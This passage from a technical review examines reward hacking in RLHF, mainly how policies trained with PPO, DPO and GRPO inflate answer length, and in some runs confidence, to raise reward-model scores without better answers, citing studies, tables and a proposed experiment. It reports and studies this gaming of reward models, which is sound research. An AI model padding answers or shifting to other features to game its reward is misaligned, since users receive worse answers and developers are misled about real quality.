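The plain win rates stay within about five points of the human ones, while the adjusted ones differ by 7 to 24 points. If the human preferences are mistaken, the adjusted rates could be an improvement. But people had good reason to like the last group of answers, and the adjustment removed all of those answers' advantage.

Dubois and colleagues showed the same error in the other direction by cutting most of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters and leaving the ones that did well intact. The plain win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' shortness rather than their uselessness. Limiting the size of φ, the length coefficient, reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

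Correcting a reward model for length can also remove useful information. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained reward models on WebGPT with and without such corrections. The uncorrected model predicted 62.2% of human choices correctly, and two existing corrections lowered this to 59.1% and 57.9%. The researchers attribute the loss to treating all questions alike, when some call for longer answers than others. For example, "Explain it to me like I'm five" calls for more detail than a question about what makes garlic spicy.

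Part of their evidence is circular. They sorted pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" groups by the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by the question alone. A correction that weakens the preference for length should therefore lose accuracy in one group and gain it in the other, whatever people's reasons were. The overall loss of three to four points does not depend on this grouping. It shows that length helped predict the annotators' choices, but it can't show whether they chose answers for their information or for their length.

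### Why studies of edited answers disagree about length

Four sets of experiments appear to give four different answers about length:

| Study | How the longer answer came about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | GPT-4o lengthened and shortened existing answers | Small average effect on scores |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | GPT-4o lengthened and shortened its own answers | Reward models prefer the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, people in 33.7% |
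| Fein and colleagues | A small model made correct maths solutions verbose | Recent reward models penalize the verbose version, an older one rewards it |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4 wrote a new answer in more detail | Ten reward models give higher average scores, and people prefer it in 61.6% of pairs |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies edited the answers. Two of them tested FsfairX, so its results can serve as a check. Hu and colleagues found that its average score rose from −1.4 for concise answers to 1.8 for ordinary ones and 2.7 for detailed ones. Yet Reber and colleagues found that length itself had little effect on its scores once they compared rewrites with other rewrites. The simplest explanation is that the detailed answers in Hu's tests contained more of what the model rewards, while Reber's rewrites mainly added words.

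The measures also differ. Reber and colleagues averaged the change in score, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often the longer version won. If lengthening raises the score by 0.1 in 60 pairs and lowers it by 0.15 in the other 40, the average effect is zero but the skew is 60%. The eight ArmoRM examples published with RATE show this kind of pattern. Fein and colleagues measured whether a verbose correct solution still beat an incorrect one. A reward model that slightly penalized verbosity could still rank most of those pairs correctly if it was good at detecting errors.

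Differences between the reward models may explain the rest. The Skywork models that preferred longer answers date from 2024, while those that penalized verbose maths solutions belong to the next generation, whose developers had curated the training data to counter verbosity. But the older models scored answers to everyday questions and the newer ones scored arithmetic solutions, and different language models rewrote the answers in each case. Separating the effect of the training data from that of the edits would require scoring the same edited answers with both generations.

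## Whether policies gain reward by changing these features

Edited answers show what a reward model or a reader prefers, but not what a policy will do in training. Premises 4 and 5 are claims about training. Premise 4 is that it adds length without the content that usually comes with it, and premise 5 is that this accounts for much of the empty reward.

Most of the evidence concerns length. Premise 4 can clearly hold for formatting, since policies used more lists and bold text after researchers deliberately biased the reward model toward them. The premise has less support for confident wording. The policies that Lamparth and colleagues trained without a length penalty did not become more confident, even though the reward model came from the Skywork family, which strongly favored blunt answers in edited pairs.

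### Three training runs from 2023

Singhal and colleagues tried to measure how much of the reward gained in RLHF comes from length. They used PPO to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters on the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD datasets. These models are small and old, and their answers stopped at about 256 tokens, so the figures describe earlier models and may not hold for current ones.

The researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers, and divided the result by the total gain.

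| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Total reward gain | Gain at similar length | Share that remains | Share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

The 2% for WebGPT is based on few comparisons, because hardly any answers from before and after training had similar lengths. Tripling the KL penalty kept the average answer at 120 tokens and gave a fairer comparison, but only 15% of the gain remained.

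The other 85% need not have been padding, because better-informed answers are also longer. In the earlier worked example, length L was informativeness plus wordiness, and the reward model scored an answer at (C + L)/3, where C was its noisy measure of the content. Suppose training makes every answer better informed by 2 units and adds no padding. C and L both rise by 2, so the average reward rises by 4/3. But before training, answers that were 2 units longer were already better informed by 1 unit on average, so the gain in informativeness at equal length is only 1. The reward at equal length therefore rises by 1/3, which is 25% of the total increase.

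If training adds 2 units of padding and nothing else, the reward rises by 2/3 overall but falls by 1/3 at equal length, so the share of the gain that remains at equal length is −50%. If training adds equal amounts of information and padding, the share is zero. On these assumptions, WebGPT's 2% would mean that training added about as much information as padding, and RLCD's 27% would require that it added no padding. These readings are only illustrations, because real reward models weigh content and length differently. But the share is not the fraction of the gain that came from better content.

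The paper's sample answers show both kinds of change. When asked which mixture a magnet will separate, the WebGPT model chose paper cups and plastic cups before training. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added several sentences of explanation, some of them wrong. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, it gave one sentence about muscle memory before training. After training, it added discomfort, safety, medical conditions and personal choice, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

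### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{T} - 1\right|$$

T is a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, a 78-token answer scores 0.5 and a 156-token answer scores 1. Another method was to draw eight answers from the starting model and keep the longest. The judge was AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. It compared each method's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. Each cell gives the average length in tokens and the win rate.

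| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 50% | 203, 50% | 59, 50% |
| PPO with the reward model | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| The same without a KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

Rewarding length alone produced nearly as much improvement, according to the judge, as ordinary RLHF. If the longer answers were better, premise 3 fails for the kind of lengthening that training produced. If they were not, the judge has the same bias as the reward model, and its assessment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF improved the answers.

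The longest-of-eight results count against the idea that the judge just preferred longer answers. On WebGPT, those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's (141 tokens against 118), but their win rate was eight points lower. RLCD shows the same pattern with a larger gap. On Stack, every method produced answers of about 250 tokens and had a win rate of 57% to 59%, so a judge biased toward length could still explain the results there.

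Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the improvement. Repetitive filler is improbable under the starting model and therefore penalized heavily, so describing more may be the way to lengthen an answer with the smallest penalty. The runs without the penalty fit this explanation, since on WebGPT and RLCD they produced much longer answers but no significant improvement. Alternatively, PPO may make a model's sampling less erratic whatever the reward, and the judge may have rated the answers higher for that reason. A run with a reward unrelated to either length or content would have tested this.

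### Attempts to stop the lengthening

The researchers tried four changes to PPO and three to the reward model. The PPO changes were tripling the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards by their running average and spread, subtracting a penalty for length, and replacing overlong answers with others from the same batch.

For the reward model, they first balanced the preference data so that, at each difference in length, the longer answer was preferred half the time. In a second version, they added pairs in which an ordinary rejected answer was preferred to an answer to a different prompt, which encourages the model to use the prompt. In a third, they trained only on pairs for which an earlier reward model's predictions had been uncertain.

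The win rates below are against ordinary PPO, and a dash marks a run with no usable result.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Tripled KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Overlong answers replaced | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Balanced data | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
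| Mismatched pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Only unsure pairs | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

None of the changes to PPO kept answers as short as the starting model's. Several runs that penalized length or replaced overlong answers did not raise the reward at all, which suggests the policy had found few ways to raise it besides lengthening answers.

The WebGPT run with rescaled rewards comes closest here to measuring premise 5. Its answers averaged 128 tokens, and the judge rated them about as highly as the 230-token answers from ordinary PPO. The extra 102 tokens accounted for 0.30 in reward, or 43% of the total gain of 0.70 in this comparison (the total was 0.82 in the binned analysis). So a large part of the reward gain came with no visible improvement in the answers. On RLCD, though, rescaling shortened the average answer by only 12 tokens, and the judge's score fell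 by nine points. Some of what the policy added there seems to have been useful, at least by the judge's assessment.

The most striking result came from balancing the Stack data, which reduced the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's (148 tokens against 203), and the judge preferred them to those of ordinary PPO. A reward model trained for harmlessness gave scores that correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), and PPO against it did not lengthen answers either. Both results suggest that the reward model was the main cause of the lengthening in these runs.

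Balancing worked badly on RLCD, where the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, and on WebGPT, where the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Singhal and colleagues looked for the reason by tracking the reward model's confidence on each training pair over several epochs. Confidence stayed low on most pairs. Where it was high, the model usually scored the longer answer higher, including on most of the high-confidence pairs it got wrong. The model may therefore learn the preference for length from a fairly small number of easy pairs, while the reasons behind the other choices are too hard for it to learn.

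### Selection compared with training

The test for causal Goodhart in *Goodhart Taxonomy* implies that quality should fall when reinforcement learning changes how answers are written, but not when best-of-n sampling picks among finished answers.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score eventually fell under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling only selects among the policy's answers, so causal Goodhart in Garrabrant's strict sense cannot explain its decline. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning began with the larger gap between proxy and gold, as one would expect if it suffered from causal Goodhart as well as whatever problems selection has. But it later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n sampling, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training is simply the more harmful method, though training can also reach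 good answers that the starting policy would almost never write.

Gao and colleagues measured quality with another reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, checked whether final answers were correct, so a preference for long answers could not affect the measure of quality. They drew up to 512 solutions per problem from a small Llama model and used an OpenAssistant reward model to select one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 draws. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

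In one example, Sarah washes 400 pounds of laundry and Raymond washes half as much. The highest-ranked of 1,000 solutions was a four-step explanation that mistakenly took half of 100 instead of half of 400. For a question about hamsters and guinea pigs, the reward model ranked a correct solution of a few short sentences 976th out of 1,000.

A defender of the causal account can reply that selection also fails when one policy's answers lack the link between length and quality found in the preference data. The longest-of-eight results support this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the judge rated the starting model's longest answers no better than its ordinary ones. In maths, the link can even reverse. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tracked Qwen3-1.7B-Base during training with GRPO, which Lamparth and colleagues also used, and found that its wrong answers tended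 to be longer than its right ones. A reward model that favours long solutions would then tend to select wrong ones.

The reply preserves the idea that the reward model overlooked a common cause, but it makes the test less informative. The same oversight can make both selection and training fail, so a decline under both is little evidence either way about whether the oversight was there. In Singhal's WebGPT results, selecting longer answers did not help but training the policy to write longer ones did, which is the opposite of the test's prediction.

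Yu and colleagues favour the extremal explanation. They trained a small network on the policy's typical solutions to predict the reward model's internal features, and used its errors as a sign that a solution was unusual. Penalising unusual solutions raised final accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 81.1%. This is good evidence that the harmful solutions were unusual, but it doesn't show that length made them unusual. The laundry solution had also left out the answer format that the prompt required.

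### Quality and length over the course of training

If quality levels off during training while answers are still as short as many in the preference data, extremal Goodhart is a poor explanation for the plateau.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train models with 2.8 billion parameters on two datasets. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 80 tokens versus 76 in a dialogue dataset from Anthropic and 38 versus 35 in a set of Reddit summaries. Yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

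The paper describes these lengths as far outside the training data. That is fair for the summaries, where lengths had a standard deviation of 14 tokens and twice the average is nearly three standard deviations above it. But the dialogues had a standard deviation of 74 tokens, so an answer of 160 tokens is only about one standard deviation above the average, and the training data included many answers of that length.

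In the dialogue run, the average answer length almost doubled within the first tenth of the first epoch. The win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Over the rest of the two epochs, the answers kept getting longer but the win rate did not improve. Quality therefore seems to have stopped rising at a fairly ordinary length, which fits the causal account better than the extremal one. A second run, with a term for length added to the DPO objective, improved steadily and ended with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long.

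Studies from 2026 agree that policies add length they don't need. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B against a reward model. Under standard GRPO, the model's answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark grew steadily from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Training that scaled rewards according to relative length raised the score from 77.2 to 92.8, a gain at least comparable to GRPO's, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens.

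*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that gives a small bonus to the shorter answers among those the reward model rates above average. The average score covers instruction following, difficult chat prompts and creative writing.

| Model | Tokens | Average score | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
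| Qwen3-4B before training | 3,792 | 20.5 | 29.2 |
| Ordinary training | 4,207 | 32.0 | 26.9 |
| With the bonus | 2,845 | 32.3 | 26.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash before training | 6,571 | 43.0 | 53.0 |
| Ordinary training | 7,199 | 60.3 | 40.1 |
| With the bonus | 4,904 | 60.0 | 39.0 |

The policies with the bonus wrote about 32% less than the ordinary ones and had nearly the same average scores, so the extra length was unnecessary, which supports premise 4. The extra length may still have added something, since the bonus may have taught the policies to express the same content in fewer words.

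The last column counts against premise 5. Instruction following got worse during training, by 13 points in GLM-4.7-Flash, and policies that wrote shorter responses did no better than those that wrote longer ones. The reward model was therefore wrongly rewarding something other than length here.

These token counts include the reasoning that the models write before their answers. They don't show how much longer the visible answers became, or whether those answers went beyond the lengths in the reward model's training data. That second question separates the causal account from the extremal one, and it is still open for current models.

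### How DPO can amplify a difference in length

DPO gives each answer an implicit reward,

$$r = \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi(\text{token}_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token}_t)},$$

where π is the policy in training and π_ref is the starting model. As *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) points out, this is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer has more terms.

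Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made every token of the preferred answers 1% more probable, while the probabilities of the rejected answers have not changed. The implicit reward is then about 0.2 for a preferred answer of 200 tokens and 0.1 for one of 100 tokens. DPO multiplies the next update for each pair by a weight that shrinks as the preferred answer's lead in implicit reward grows, here 0.45 for the long answer and 0.475 for the short one. If each token contributes one unit to the update before weighting, the long answer contributes 200 × 0.45 = 90 units and the short one 100 × 0.475 = 47.5. Nearly all of these units make the policy more likely to continue instead of stopping.

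A long rejected answer is likewise pushed down strongly. If long and short answers were preferred equally often, the two effects would roughly cancel at the start of training. The sum therefore amplifies a difference already in the data, such as the four-token gap in the dialogue set. This could help explain how such a small difference led to answers twice as long.

The summing could also help explain another finding by Park and colleagues. The implicit reward had little correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. They take this as evidence of a failure outside the training data, but length would correlate with the implicit reward even if the policy had extrapolated nothing. The average log ratio on a policy's own answers is its KL divergence from the starting model, which is never negative. If the log ratio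 averages 0.05 per token and β is 0.1, an answer of 100 tokens gets an implicit reward of 0.5 and an answer of 200 tokens gets 1.0.

The same arithmetic may explain a result in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024). The paper used the implicit reward to pick winners and losers among a policy's own answers, and the winners were 1,031 characters longer on average. It suggests that the likely cause is annotators' preference for verbose answers.

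Developers can remove the effect by averaging over tokens instead of summing, as *Limite 1B* (2026) does. This gives both preferred answers in the example the same implicit reward. DPO also lengthened answers in all three of Singhal's settings, but by less than PPO did. On WebGPT, DPO lengthened them from 100 to 164 tokens.

### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

GRPO doesn't need a model of human preferences. For each question, it samples a group of answers and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then divides the update for each answer by the number of tokens in that answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that dividing by the number of tokens treats long and short answers differently.

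If two wrong answers of 100 and 400 tokens each have an advantage of −1, each token of the short answer gets a push of −0.01 and each token of the long one gets −0.0025. The policy therefore learns to avoid short mistakes more strongly than long ones. For right answers the push is positive, so short ones are reinforced most strongly. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that training only on right answers would therefore favour shorter answers, while training only on wrong ones would favour longer answers.

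The combined effect on average length is less obvious. If the right and wrong answers in a group have the same mixture of lengths, right answers get shorter and wrong ones get longer, and the two effects cancel. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard questions increase average length because more of the sampled answers are wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. For example, with one right answer in four, the right one has an advantage of 1.73 and the three wrong ones have −0.58 each.

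Liu and colleagues tested the effect by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a version without the divisions by length and by standard deviation. Answers got longer under both as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, answers kept getting longer only under GRPO. On the test problems, wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO. A biased reward model could not have caused this, because the reward depended only on correctness. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, since Dr. GRPO removes both divisions.

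The problem could also affect ordinary RLHF. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divide by answer length, although the PPO formula does not. One of the five is TRL, the library Singhal and colleagues used. The algorithm may also have contributed to the doubling in length of Qwen3-8B's answers under standard GRPO.

But the algorithm alone does not determine whether answers get longer or shorter. PPO shortened answers in Singhal's run with balanced Stack data. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that median length fell during reinforcement learning for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the same algorithm lengthened a model's answers when the training data included an extra set of maths problems and shortened them drastically without that set.

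*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) changed the reward. Under standard GRPO that rewarded only the outcome, answers shrank almost to nothing. With a rubric that also rewarded reasoning steps, and no length penalty, they grew out of control without a matching gain in correctness. The normalization seems to matter less than what the reward favours on the given questions. Removing GRPO's two divisions doesn't reliably improve performance either, and *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear gain.

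### An experiment that could decide

None of these studies both compares selection with training at equal lengths and has quality judged by people who weren't involved in the original labeling. An experiment that did both could distinguish between most of the rival explanations.

A test of the causal account would begin with several hundred prompts and two pools of answers, one from the starting policy and one from many different models. Raters would score both pools. If longer answers are better in the mixed pool but not in the policy's own, the common cause of length and quality varies among models but hardly varies within one. In that case, selecting from the policy's answers alone can't test the causal account.

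Next, the researchers would train the policy against an ordinary reward model, dividing the updates by a constant instead of by answer length. They would stop when answers are perhaps 40% longer than before but still within the usual range of lengths in the preference data. For each answer from the trained policy, they would pick an answer of the same length from each pool. A control run would use the same algorithm with a reward model that doesn't respond to padding in edited pairs.

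The raters would need time and sources to check facts, and some questions should have right and wrong answers. A separate group would give quick preferences, as annotators usually do. The experiment would need about 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50%, somewhat more than the 500 that Singhal and colleagues used.

| Result | Account it would support |
|---|---|
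| Longer answers in the mixed pool are better, but trained answers of the same length are no better than the starting policy's usual ones | Causal Goodhart |
| Trained answers improve with length and get worse only beyond the range of the preference data | Extremal Goodhart |
| Quick annotators prefer the trained answers and careful raters do not | People like the feature |
| The control run lengthens answers just as much | The training algorithm |
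| Trained answers score higher than selected ones of equal length and are no better | Noise, or some other feature |

Testing premise 5 would take one more step. Editors would delete the passages that the careful raters had marked as padding in the trained policy's answers, and the reward model would score the shortened versions. Dividing the drop in score by the reward gained without any improvement in quality would give the share of that reward that padding explains.

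## What happens when the reward is corrected for one feature

Another way to test the causal account is to change the reward. If a policy pads its answers because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, removing that effect should stop the padding without making the answers worse. If quality falls, some of the length was probably useful. If another flaw replaces the padding, length may not have been the only feature that raised the score.

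Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected reward models by retraining them, and Fein and colleagues by removing a direction from the models' internal representation. Both groups tested how the corrected models ranked fixed sets of answers. But the causal account also includes a prediction about policies, and testing it requires optimizing a policy against the corrected reward.

### Pairs that separate length from content

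Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, start from a causal graph in which an answer's content and its length both shape the text, and the text determines the score. To separate the two, they had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of counterfactual pair:

- **Similar content, different length.** GPT-4o-mini adds or deletes filler and redundant sentences but keeps the meaning.
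- **Different content, similar length.** GPT-4o-mini removes details or substitutes other information while keeping the length about the same.

Two lengths count as similar if they fall in the same one of five bins.

The researchers began with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B, but scores B above A′, a rewrite of A by GPT-4o-mini at B's length. The rewrite has then flipped the model's preference. The researchers counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of its rewrites caused a flip, and 47% of the pairs met this test. For these pairs, they trained the reward model to score B above A′ and original answers above degraded versions of similar length, using 412,286 training pairs in total.

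A flip is good evidence of length bias only if A′ has the same content as A. If GPT-4o-mini dropped a useful detail, B may be the better answer. A classifier checked the rewrites and rejected under 1% of them. The label "B beats A′" also repeats a reward model's choice, so it adds no new human judgement.

The table compares a reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B before and after this training. The last row uses votes from Chatbot Arena.

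| Test | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat questions | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Pairs in which people chose a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |

Guessing would score 50% on each of these tests. The correction removed the preference for length, but the corrected model hardly distinguished good answers from bad ones. The drop on ordinary chat questions suggests that the uncorrected model's score there came mostly from favoring longer answers.

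Kim and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, which makes their experiment a more direct test of the causal account. They compared the policies with Llama-2-7B-chat on the AlpacaEval benchmark. ODIN is an earlier correction that gives the reward model separate outputs for content and style.

| Policy | Average length | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
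| PPO with the original reward model | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| PPO with the corrected reward model | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |
| PPO with ODIN | 1,026 | 11.3% | 12.2% |

With the corrected reward model, the policy wrote 45% less than with the original and won more often, even before any adjustment for length. Shorter responses alone can't explain the higher win rate, because the ODIN policy's responses were about as short and it did much worse. This suggests that much of the original length was unnecessary, as premise 3 predicts.

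The result fits premise 4 less well. PPO with the original reward model did not lengthen the answers, so the correction had no PPO padding to prevent. The corrected reward instead shortened answers that were already long after supervised training. It is also odd that a reward model at chance level trained a better policy. It may have learned to recognize vague or degraded answers, which would help in training without raising its RewardBench score. The policy results cover only win rates and lengths, so they don't show whether the shorter answers also became more confident or flattering.

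### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for such side effects. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\text{reward} = r - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each value. At λ = 8, every extra token costs 0.08 points.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
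|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model has to answer in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, did not change to a statistically significant degree, and neither did sycophancy. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused both changes, rather than reinforcement learning alone.

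Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their explanation, the policy could no longer gain reward through length, so optimization moved to confidence. Part of this is plausible, because Fein and colleagues found that Skywork reward models strongly favour blunt answers over hedged ones. Deleting a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" should therefore raise the reward model's score. If the phrase takes nine tokens, deleting it also reduces the length penalty by 0.72 points at λ = 8.

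But the loss of accuracy would explain the overconfidence at least as well. Confidence rose by 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, and a model whose accuracy drops that far becomes overconfident even if its stated confidence stays the same. A preference for confident wording does not obviously explain the drop in accuracy.

The penalty may have removed useful text. A model that writes less before committing to an answer has less opportunity to recall relevant facts or notice a mistake. This would do more harm on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, where the right answer is among the options. The unchanged MMLU score suggests that the model kept its knowledge but became worse at using it in its own answers.

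The size of the penalty also matters. The researchers chose λ themselves instead of estimating it from the reward model's response to length. In tests by Fein and colleagues, reward models from this family penalized verbose maths solutions and showed only a weak correlation with length on general prompts. Adding a large penalty to such a model may create a preference for short answers, because the model had little preference for long ones to begin with. This overcorrection could happen even if the reward model had no other biases.

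### Corrections that work only on average

A correction can also go wrong when researchers estimate its size from the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a length correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. The correction fits a smooth curve of score against length, then subtracts the curve from the scores.

Across five reward models on AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. These figures pool answers to many prompts, whereas best-of-n sampling and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models all ended up with negative correlations, three of which were stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K maths problems, all five models ended up with positive correlations, which were larger than before for the same four models.

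Suppose, for example, that an easy question gets short answers that score 1 and a harder question gets long answers that score 2. Within each question, length doesn't affect the score.

| Question | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Easy | 60 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Hard | 140 | 2 | 0.65 |
| Hard | 160 | 2 | 0.46 |

The best-fitting line through the four original scores rises by about 0.0096 points per word. Subtracting this line reduces the pooled correlation between length and score to zero. But the shorter answer to each question now scores 0.19 points higher than the longer one, although the original reward model scored them equally.

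Best-of-n sampling with the corrected scores gave a lower length-adjusted win rate than the original scores in two AlpacaEval comparisons and a higher one in two others. With one reward model, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 percentage points. In the re-test, Fein and colleagues' direction removal still improved quality with four of the five reward models.

The pooled correlation is therefore a poor test of whether a correction has worked, because it can fall to nearly zero while the reward model acquires a new bias in the comparisons that optimization uses. This failure differs from the one in the GRPO experiment because the new bias is still about length.

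### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues prove, more generally, that testers cannot tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a correction removed a bias or instead shifted another feature or removed something useful. This is true even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

A correction's effect depends on which features are correlated in the policy's own answers, and a fixed test set from elsewhere may not show those correlations. The proof uses a simple setting with three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds them with equal weight, and the correction removes length from the sum. The features are independent in the test set.

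In the starting policy's answers, length has a correlation of $\rho_{LC}$ with confidence and $\rho_{LQ}$ with quality. Every feature is normally distributed with variance 1, and training reaches the ideal policy for a KL penalty of β. Removing length from the reward then changes the policy's average confidence and quality by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}.$$

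A reward for length pulls along whatever is correlated with length, and removing the reward removes that pull. With β = 1, four starting policies give four outcomes:

| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
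| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows have the same reward model, correction and test set, so any score calculated on that test set is the same for all four. Adding more questions or features to the test would not distinguish the rows, as long as its answers stayed fixed. The theorem covers the main accuracy scores of RewardBench and RM-Bench.

Tests that only rank answers can also miss a change in the scale of the reward. A correction that halves every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but in training with a KL penalty it has the same effect as doubling the penalty coefficient β. The policy then moves less from its starting point, and a developer might mistake this for evidence that the correction fixed the exploitation.

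The theorem shows that fixed tests can't guarantee a good outcome, but they may still predict one fairly well. Lamparth and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of noise in the labels. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the success of the optimized policies was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO.

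One exception is when the test answers come from the starting policy and β is known. Researchers can then reweight those answers to estimate what the ideal policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

Otherwise, researchers have to optimize a policy and measure both its quality and the features they did not target. A second theorem states that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome. This is nearly true by definition, because the same measurements define the outcomes. The theorem also assumes that researchers can measure true quality and have a complete list of the spurious features. With a partial list, they can only say that no listed feature has shifted.

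Few studies come close to meeting this standard. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting rewards or preference training. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, including two where the drop appeared only in the re-test. Twelve others reported better answers after optimization but did not report other features that might have changed. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of optimized answers. None of the 30 measured the confidence of an optimized policy.

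### Whether the shift points to a common cause

A causal account with several spurious features seems to predict that correcting the reward for one will shift exploitation to the others. A reward model could learn to reward length, formatting and confident tone because all three accompany knowledge. If a developer then removes the reward for length, the policy can still gain from formatting and confident tone. An account in which length is the only spurious feature does not predict this shift, because removing the reward for length should leave the policy with nothing else to exploit.

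In the table's row for bias substitution, confidence falls by 0.5. This counts as bias substitution because the definition includes any change in an untargeted spurious feature, even a decrease.

If knowledge made the policy's answers both longer and more confident, $\rho_{LC}$ would be positive, and removing the reward for length would lower both length and confidence. For confidence to rise, as it did in the GRPO runs, the two have to trade off in the policy's answers. This is plausible because hedges add words. A common cause in the preference data can therefore explain why a reward model rewards several features, but it does not by itself explain why one feature rises when another falls.

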